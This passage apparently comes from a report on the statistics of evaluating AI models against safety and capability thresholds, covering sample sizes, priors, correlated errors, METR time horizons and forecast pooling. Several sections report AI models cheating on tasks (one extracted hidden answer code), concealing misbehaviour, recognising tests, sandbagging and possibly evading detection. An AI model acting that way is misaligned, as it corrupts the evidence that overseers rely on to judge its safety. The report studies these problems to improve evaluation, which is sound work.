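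Kaur assumed the harm rates and did not run any models through the suites. In the calculation, the suites differ only in size. Two of them don't count harmful outputs, since XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The figures are best read as limits on what any suite of that size could show.

Comparing two models takes more data than checking one. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, the chance is 23%.

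Kaur also measures how far a result should move a forecaster's opinion. Suppose a forecaster thinks the harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 trials with no harmful outputs, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%, because a clean record was likely either way. In the first comparison, even a single harmful output in 520 trials would lower the probability of the 1% rate, to 13%, because the forecaster would expect about five at that rate.

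What a set of tests can show depends on what counts as a trial. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, stated that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic had drawn five responses to each prompt and did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were bad, so the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users, can't be calculated. A skilled attacker who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last, has completed one trial. Counting it as a hundred would make a result with no failures look far stronger than it is.

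The prompts also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary users. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

### Getting more from each test

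A small number of tests can be strong evidence if safe and dangerous models respond to them very differently. Kaur gives the example of an expert campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, because the campaign would fail against 90% of safe models but only 10% of dangerous ones. A passive benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts without an unsafe response to match that, if dangerous models respond unsafely to 0.1% of prompts and safe models to 0.05%. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of safe models, its failure would reduce the odds only by a factor of 1.5.

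These percentages are invented for illustration. To measure the first, a developer has to run the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports the result. Sandbagging would make the campaign less informative than the measurement suggests.

In ordinary software, testers can sometimes concentrate on the inputs that could trigger a fault. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a program whose fault can appear only for inputs that make up 0.57% of use. One test of those inputs is worth about 176 tests of randomly chosen inputs. If 100 tests of those inputs found nothing, the failure rate among them would be at most 3%, and the overall rate at most 0.017%. Calculating the overall rate requires knowing what share of use those inputs make up, but developers of chatbots rarely know what share of requests will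 come from determined attackers.

### From a limit to a probability

The probability that a model's failure rate is below 9.5% depends on both the test results and a prior, which is the forecaster's opinion before seeing the tests. People often misread a 95% upper limit of 9.5%, which uses no prior, as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 9.5%.

Suppose a model has passed all 30 of its trials, and two forecasters each estimate the probability that its failure rate is below 1%. The first starts from a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. Her updated distribution is Beta(1, 31), so her probability is 1 − 0.99^31 = 27%. The second starts from a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1%. His updated distribution is Beta(1, 129), so his probability is 1 − 0.99^129 = 73%.

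Most of that gap existed before the tests. The first forecaster began at 1% and the second at 63%, and the 30 trials raised her estimate a lot and his by ten percentage points. After 300 clean trials they would be at 95% and 98%, and the choice of prior would hardly matter. If the requirement were 1 in 1,000, the 30 trials would leave them at 3% and 12%, and neither would have grounds to report that the model probably meets it.

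Although it looks neutral, the uniform prior implies an even chance that the model fails more than half the time, which is hard to believe of a model trained to refuse. It does make the common reading of the 95% limit almost exactly right. The Beta(1, 99) prior is equivalent to a uniform prior updated on 98 clean trials. A forecaster who uses it should be able to point to evidence about as strong as that, perhaps the record of an earlier model with similar safeguards.

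How much evidence to demand also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs 915 trials without a harmful result to tell a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 9,204 to tell 0.1% from 0.05%.

### Three successes in ten runs

When a test produces some successes and some failures, the usual tool is the exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines. The lower end of a 95% interval is the success rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many successes as were observed. The upper end is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. If n trials produce no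 successes, the lower end is zero and the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), a little above the one-sided limit used so far. For rare harms, the lower end therefore stays at zero until the first harmful output, however many trials come before it.

Results from the AI Security Institute's (AISI) network range show how wide these intervals are. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI announced that a later version of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10 runs.

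The exact 95% intervals are about 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the second, so they mostly overlap. If the two checkpoints had the same success rate, chance would split nine successes at least this unevenly 37% of the time, so the doubling by itself is weak evidence of improvement.

The newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 runs on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the April version of Mythos Preview as much stronger than the early one. A forecaster who knew this could reasonably believe that the model had improved but be unsure by how much.

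With so few runs, a difference of three successes can change a threshold forecast substantially. Suppose a developer's threshold were a true success rate of at least 50% on this range. A forecaster who started from a uniform prior would put the probability that the model had reached it at 11% after 3 successes in 10 runs and at 73% after 6 in 10.

For a threshold that describes what a model can do at all, one genuine success is more conclusive than any number of failures. The three finished runs showed that Mythos Preview could carry out the whole attack. Neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5.4 finished any of its ten full-length runs, but the upper limit on the success rate after ten failures is 26%, so either might have had a real chance of success on each attempt. The average number of steps completed, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, gives a forecaster more information than a count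 of zero successes.

The intervals apply only to this network under these test conditions. AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and expected performance to keep rising beyond that. The network also had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A hundred more runs would narrow the intervals but would not measure how well the model would do against a defended company.

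### The trial of laboratory novices

Many capability thresholds in biology are about AI helping people without expertise. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI models, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

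The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know who had used AI. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

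Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, as did five of the 76 without it. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI help might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.18.

Nine successes are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that low completion rates limited the trial's power. After seeing the results, they fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds 95% of the probability,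 given the model and its prior) of 0.74 to 2.62.

That interval includes both no effect and a meaningful one. If the estimate is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that AI help at least doubles success. The pooled analysis deserves less weight than the registered outcome because the team chose it afterwards and it assumes that the tasks have something in common. Still, some other results also suggest that AI helps. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had more people succeed at 21 of the steps.

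A developer could fairly cite the trial as evidence against a several-fold increase caused by mid-2025 models. The trial does not prove that those models give novices no useful help, and its statistical interval does not account for the stronger models released since.

### Repeated attempts and saved progress

The bounds so far apply to a single trial, but attackers can try repeatedly. Suppose 3,000 clean trials support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the true rate is just under that, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Keeping that chance to 5% requires a failure rate of about 5 in 100,000, which would take about 58,000 clean trials to support. On the network range, a 30% success rate per run becomes an 83% chance of at least one success over five independent runs. The ends of the 7% to 65% interval become 29% and over 99%.

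In tasks with several steps, the risk also depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Evaluators often divide a long task into milestones and run the model a few times from a prepared state before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what a record with no successes then implies about a campaign of many attempts. Suppose there are k milestones, each with success probability p, and B attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone.

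If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, it must pass all k milestones in a row. When success is rare, its chance of finishing within B attempts is about B × p^k, where p is the chance that an attempt at a milestone succeeds. If the model keeps its progress, it needs only k successes in total, and the chance is about (Bp)^k / k!. This chance grows in proportion to B^k rather than B, so additional attempts raise it much faster.

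The researchers apply this to a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. If the success rate is the same at every milestone, forty failures with no successes give it a 97.5% upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/40) = 8.8%. At that rate, the probability of four successes in a row is about 6 in 100,000. If each failure erases all progress, the chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends that to 185. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, the chance stays below 1% for only 10 attempts.

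The difference is larger at 100 attempts. Based on the record, the chance of finishing is at most about 0.6% with full resets, but could be as high as 98% with saved progress. Real attackers can often save progress, for instance by keeping control of a machine they have already broken into.

Even the smaller figure of 10 attempts depends on an untested assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as those the model would have in a real campaign, whatever had happened earlier in it. The model may also find a route that skips a milestone. The researchers cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that milestone-based estimates can understate how often a model completes the whole task.

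### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

A clean test record is evidence only about failures that the testers would have recognised. When a system fails during testing, its developer can often fix the problem, and the remaining worry is a new type of failure. The probability that the next use will produce one is called the missing mass. The classic Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If 1,000 sessions contain 40 types of failure that each appeared once, the estimated chance of a new type in the next session is 4%.

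Developers usually look at their results as they test and decide whether to continue, rather than fixing the number of tests in advance. A developer who keeps checking an ordinary 95% limit until it looks good enough will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give a limit that remains valid no matter when the developer stops.

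The method works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the chance of a test session revealing a new type of failure is below, say, 10%. She gains a little from each session that reveals no new type and loses more from each session that does. If the true chance is 10% or higher, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so she has at most a 5% chance of ever turning her dollar into twenty. If she reaches twenty dollars, the developer can stop testing and conclude that the chance is below 10%. The full method also spreads the money over bets that begin at different times, because new failures are common early in testing.

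Li and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, using a language model to help sort the failures into 538 types. The chance of a new type began at about 15% and fell slowly to below 10%. Certifying that it was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. Thirty trials without a failure would have put the same limit on the chance of any failure, but a system that keeps failing in new ways can't produce such a record. Its developer can certify the limit on new types only after most of the common types have appeared.

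The result depends on how finely the developer sorts failures, since narrower categories make more failures count as new. It also assumes that future use will resemble the sessions tested, or differ from them in a known way. The method counts every new type of failure equally, regardless of how much harm it could do. A failure that could kill thousands of people but occurs once in ten million sessions adds almost nothing to the missing mass, so a developer can bring the limit down to 10%, or even 0.1%, without learning anything about that failure.

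## What changes when errors in the evidence move together?

The limits for small samples assume that the trials are independent. But a developer runs one model on one set of tasks, using the same software and scoring rule throughout, and a fault in any of these pushes every result in the same direction. When errors are correlated in this way, the measurements provide less information than their number suggests, and often much less.

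### What an average is worth

Suppose a forecaster has n measurements of a model's ability. Each equals the true value plus an error, all the errors have standard deviation σ, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance (the standard deviation squared) of the sum of the errors has two parts. The n errors contribute σ² each, and the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contribute ρσ² each. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

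σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

When ρ = 0, the variance of the average is σ²/n, which shrinks towards zero as measurements accumulate. When ρ = 1, it is σ², so the average is no more precise than a single measurement.

The effective sample size is the number of independent measurements that would give the same variance. Setting σ² divided by that number equal to the expression above gives

n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ],

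which never exceeds 1/ρ. To see why, split each error into a part that all the measurements share, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging wears away the separate parts and leaves the shared part untouched.

| Measurements | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number, ρ = 0.3 | Effective number, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
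| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which is easy to dismiss, makes 100 measurements worth about nine.

### Many runs in a few environments

Evaluators often run a model many times in each of a few environments, such as simulated networks. If an environment has a bug or happens to suit the model, that affects every run in it. If there are m runs per environment, the correlation is ρ between runs in the same environment and zero between runs in different ones. N runs then give as much information as N/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent runs. For example, 100 runs spread evenly over 10 environments, with a correlation of 0.5 within each, give as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 18 independent runs.

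If the model succeeds in 50 of those 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 73%, where independent runs would have given 40% to 60%. If it never fails, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 15% instead of 3%. (The second figure is rough, because the formula describes the spread of an average and not the chance of a clean record.)

Running the same 10 environments ten times as often would raise the effective number only from 18 to 20. Spreading the original 100 runs over 50 environments would raise it to 67, but would require building 40 more environments.

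Real correlations can be higher than 0.5. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the model's 50% horizon. METR runs each task six times. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If we treat the mixed tasks as coin flips, the other two-thirds have success rates of 0 or 1, each 0.5 from the average, so the variance of the success rates is 2/3 × 0.25. Dividing that by 0.25, the variance of a single run, gives a correlation of about 0.67 between runs of the same task. Six runs then provide about as much information as 1.4 independent runs. The real correlation is probably somewhat lower, since a model with a 90% chance on a task would also pass all six runs about half the time. Still,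 most of what METR learns about a task of this length comes from the first run or two.

### What correlation does to the odds of crossing

Suppose five estimates of a model's score average 5 points below a developer's threshold, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of 10/√5 ≈ 4.5, and the chance that the true score is over the threshold is about 13%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the average is 100 × 3.4/5 = 68, the standard deviation is 8.2, and the chance is about 27%. (Both figures assume bell-shaped errors and no other information about the model.)

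If the five estimates had averaged 5 points above the threshold, the chance would have been 87% under independence and 73% with the correlation. A forecaster who ignores positive correlation leaves out a source of error, so her probabilities come out too close to 0% or 100%. Collecting more estimates with the same correlation doesn't help much. Twenty independent estimates with the same average would lower the 13% to about 1%, but with a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number would lower the 27% only to about 26%.

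A forecaster cannot detect shared error from the spread of the estimates. An error common to all five shifts them equally, so with a correlation of 0.6 they would typically differ as if each had a standard deviation of 6.3 points, not 10. A forecaster who judged the error from that spread and assumed independence would put the chance of a crossing at 4%. She has to estimate the shared error from what she knows about how the measurements were made.

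She could instead measure how often AI models make the same mistakes, but *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that what she can conclude depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and two models each answer 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones correctly. Each model scores 50%, so a baseline that considers only overall scores implies that they will be both right or both wrong on half the questions. They will actually match on 82%, even if only difficulty connects their answers.

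When Jo and colleagues allowed for how hard each question was in results from 72 models on 14,042 questions, most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when analyzed alone, and a correlation emerged as they added models from other companies.

A threshold forecast should generally not correct for difficulty. If a test is easier than the work the threshold describes, every score on it will be too high, and correcting for difficulty within the test won't reveal that.

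### Few long tasks

METR publishes enough about its time horizons to show several kinds of shared error. It tests each model on about 230 tasks, grouped into some 80 families of similar tasks, and has a human completion time t for each task. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success is 1/[1 + (t/h)^β], where h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

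METR (2026) computes a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing a random set of families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refitting the curve each time. Since whole families enter or drop out together, the interval accounts for clustering. It often extends a factor of two in each direction. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR's 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. If horizons double every four months, the two ends are about 11 months of progress apart.

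METR's test suite contains few long tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number taking eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). With the larger suite, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), which put the upper end at about 5.5 times the estimate. METR needs tasks that a model can't do in order to set an upper limit on its ability, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR now marks any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable.

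A few tasks can also change the estimate itself. When METR removed the tasks whose text is public, most models' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts on four of them, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

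### Errors that no interval includes

Redrawing tasks at random shows how much the result depends on which tasks METR chose, but it can't detect a mistake in how METR treats all of them.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizon for weak models and raise it for strong ones, because the suite has few tasks long enough to constrain the far end of the curve. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less. At four months per doubling, a 20% cut equals less than six weeks of progress. But a forecaster who averaged several recent horizons in February would have had the same error in all of them, and it would also have made progress look slightly faster than it was.

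Horizon estimates still depend on the shape of the fitted curve. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without failures on easy tasks the fitted curve became steeper and reached 50% sooner. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

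Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the use of human time as a scale for AI progress. He used data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted through the 2-to-30-minute range would make progress look faster than it was for every model that passed through that range.

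The human times are noisy as well. METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Its analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three. Because of this noise, the longest listed times are more likely to be too high than too low, which inflates the horizons of models near the upper limit of the suite.

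To estimate the effect, METR added more noise of the same kind, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that the true 50% horizons of frontier models could be about 30% lower, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

Suppose a developer had set a threshold at a 40-hour horizon. If the uncertainty about Mythos Preview is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the interval of 8.5 to 55 hours implies a 10% chance that the model was over the threshold. If task-length errors had inflated its estimated horizon so that the true value was 30% lower, the chance would be 2%. The forecaster could not learn which probability to use by running the model a hundred more times on each task.

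### Scoring, harness and prompting

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT‑5.6 Sol is an extreme case of a result that depends on the scoring rule. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours.

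The lowest and highest values are more than four doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. GPT‑5.6 Sol would have missed the hypothetical 40-hour threshold under METR's usual rule and passed it under either alternative. The rules measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves by permitted means, but it may underrate a model that could have solved the task without cheating.

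METR considered none of the three values robust. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That was sensible because those scores don't depend on how METR treats cheating, although they all come from the company being evaluated.

A harness, or scaffold, is the software that gives a model its tools and passes results back to it. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR has run most models in one harness of its own. If that harness handles long tasks badly, every model run in it scores too low. METR tries to limit the problem by testing each new model on a small, separate set of tasks, where it can choose a different harness and fix spurious failures. The remaining error then varies more between models.

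Weak prompting also lowers all the scores. Because the direction of the error is known, a forecaster who suspects it should raise her central estimate as well as widen her range. Suppose she thinks weak prompting lowered each of the five estimates, which averaged 5 points below the threshold, by 3 points. Correcting for this narrows the gap to 2 points, and with a standard deviation of 8.2, the chance of crossing the threshold rises from 27% to about 40%.

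These sources of error can also be linked. METR believes that the prompts in a harness and the wording of the tasks influence how often a model cheats, so changing a prompt can alter both the model's performance and the number of attempts that the scoring rule rejects. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes recording what each piece of evidence depends on, so that evaluators know which results to doubt when a component changes. Nobody has yet tested whether this improves decisions, but a forecaster needs such a list of shared components to guess at ρ.

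### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell they are being tested. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT‑5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, every test it recognises is wrong in the same way.

Suppose a model gives harmful help in 2% of the real requests that ask for it, but recognises 80% of tests as tests and never misbehaves in those. The measured rate will be 0.4%, and running more trials will make that figure more precise without bringing it closer to 2%. Suppose instead that a test of 3,000 trials produces no failures, which would ordinarily support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the model recognised 80% of the trials, only 600 were informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 1 in 200. If it recognised all of them, the result is compatible with any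 failure rate.

This bias makes a model look safer than it is in a test for a safety requirement, and a model that holds back will also look weaker than it is in a test for a capability threshold. A forecaster who treats a clean safety record and a low capability score as separate reassurances may be counting the effects of one deception as two pieces of evidence.

GPT‑5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI caught and reported this, since worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because they may have learned to evade detection. It thinks an ordinary evaluation before release can't determine whether they have, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. A forecaster therefore can't treat a fall in detected misbehaviour as straightforward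 evidence that a safety requirement is closer to being met.

### A whole suite unlike real work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that all the tasks in METR's original suite involved software engineering or research. A computer can also score them automatically. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists further differences from real work that METR had described: the tasks involve no other agents, seldom limit resources and rarely punish mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That conclusion is too strong, because METR found similar exponential trends in other domains. But the time horizons in those domains were at different levels, and whether a developer meets a threshold depends on the level.

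Internal company data suggest how large the error might be for AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. These rates correspond to a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, whereas METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February. The success rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

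In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that time horizons inferred from benchmarks, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Part of this gap comes from a difference in units. METR's times come from skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would leave a three- to fourfold gap. Naam also had to extrapolate the benchmark horizons from a general capability index, so the exact multiples deserve little weight.

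Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, supports the same conclusion with different evidence. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that lead its capability index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also states in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which retells a report by MIT Technology Review, describes an expanded suite with far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful.

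Longer tasks should help set an upper bound on the strongest models' time horizons, but METR estimated how long those tasks would take humans, so the error in task lengths probably remains. Open-ended tasks reduce the bias towards work that a computer can score. They also add a new source of shared error, because the same few judges may apply the same tastes to every model.

### Comparing two models and judging one

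The same correlation that makes a forecast about a threshold less reliable can make a comparison between two measurements more precise. If both measurements have standard deviation σ and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). When ρ = 0, the difference is less certain than either measurement. When ρ is above 0.5, it is more certain, and when ρ = 1, the errors cancel completely.

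Suppose one model has an estimated horizon of 6 hours and another 12, each with a 95% interval from half the estimate to double it, so the intervals overlap. If the errors were independent, the chance that the second model is really better would be 92%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because both models did the same tasks, the chance is 99.9%. The chance that the second model's horizon exceeds 16 hours is about 21% either way.

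METR calculates each model's interval separately, so overlapping intervals on its chart don't mean that the models are indistinguishable. Resampling the same tasks for both models at once would give a proper interval for the difference between them.

When two models are compared, an error cancels only if it affects both equally. Overestimated task lengths largely cancel if the models are about equally capable, and so does a harness that handicaps both to the same degree. The penalty that METR removed in March did not fully cancel between an old model and a new one, because it had raised the horizons of recent models more. Cheating and test recognition vary between models, so they can badly distort a comparison. Compared with a model that never cheats, GPT‑5.6 Sol could come out slightly ahead or far ahead, depending on the scoring rule.

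None of these errors cancel when a model is compared with a fixed threshold, because the threshold describes something in the world and does not share the test's errors. The one partial exception is when a developer has chosen a score on a particular test as its sign of danger, as OpenAI does with its indicative thresholds. A forecast of whether the model will reach that score can ignore how the test differs from reality, but the errors matter again when someone has to decide what the score means.

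Evidence with a different source of error is more useful than another result from the same suite. If five estimates each have a standard deviation of 10 and every pair has a correlation of 0.6, their average has a standard deviation of 8.2. A sixth estimate of the same kind lowers that by less than 0.1. A measurement with the same standard deviation but an independent error lowers it to 6.4, if the forecaster weights the two sources by their precision. For a threshold on AI research, a small audit of real work inside the company could provide such a measurement, as long as the auditors don't take their tasks and scoring rules from the benchmark.

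## How much do several agreeing forecasters add?

Forecasts about thresholds often come from several people or several AI models and have to be combined into one figure. Agreement among them should raise confidence more if each forecaster knew something the others didn't, because forecasters who read the same reports can make the same mistakes, just as tests built on the same tasks do.

### Mean, median and average log odds

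Suppose five forecasters put the chance that a developer will declare a crossing this year at 1%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 40%. The mean is 23% and the median, the middle forecast, is 25%. Another common rule averages the log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Averaging the five log odds and converting back to a probability gives 16%.

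The rules differ mainly in how much weight they give the 1% forecast. If that forecaster had said 0.1% instead, the mean and the median would have stayed about the same, but the log-odds average would have dropped to 11%. On the log-odds scale, going from 1% to 0.1% is as large a step as going from 50% to 91%. Giving her forecast that much influence makes sense if she has strong evidence, but not if she is careless with small numbers. The median protects against one careless forecaster, but it also ignores one who has better information than the others. Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. SaferAI's simulation draws one expert at random each time, which in effect takes a mean.

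Under all of these rules, the result lies between the lowest and highest forecasts, so five forecasts of 30% always give 30%. That result can be badly wrong if the forecasters have independent evidence.

### Five forecasters who all say 30%

Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, assumes that all forecasters start from a shared prior, the probability that their common background information supports. Each forecast then shows how far the forecaster's own evidence moved her from that prior.

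With a prior of 50%, the starting odds are 1. A forecast of 30% means odds of 3/7, so each forecaster's evidence against the event multiplied the odds by about 0.43. If the five forecasters' evidence is independent, all five factors apply, and the odds become (3/7)⁵ ≈ 0.014, or a probability of about 1%.

With a prior of 10%, the starting odds are 1/9. To reach odds of 3/7, each of the five forecasters must have found favourable evidence that multiplied the odds by 27/7 ≈ 3.86. Together, their evidence multiplies the odds by 3.86⁵ ≈ 854, which gives odds of about 95 to 1 and a probability of about 99%.

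If the five had read one report and knew nothing else, there is only one piece of evidence to count, and the answer stays 30% whatever the prior was. (Independence here means that once we know whether the event happens, one forecaster's evidence tells us nothing more about another's.)

To combine N forecasts based on independent evidence, add their log odds and subtract the log odds of the prior N − 1 times. Kahn remarks that people who present this rule often neglect the prior. Leaving it out is the same as assuming a prior of 50%, which in the second case would give 1% instead of the correct 99%.

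When the forecasters' evidence partly overlaps, Kahn's model multiplies their shared distance from the prior, in log odds, by the effective sample size. For five forecasts of 30%, that gives:

| Correlation between forecasters | Effective number | Pooled forecast, prior of 50% | Pooled forecast, prior of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 9% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 22% | 45% |
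| 0.8 | 1.2 | 27% | 36% |
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 30% |

The model assumes that log odds follow a bell curve and that each forecaster is well calibrated, so the extreme entries may be unreliable. Five people will rarely have five separate pieces of evidence this strong about one company's next announcement.

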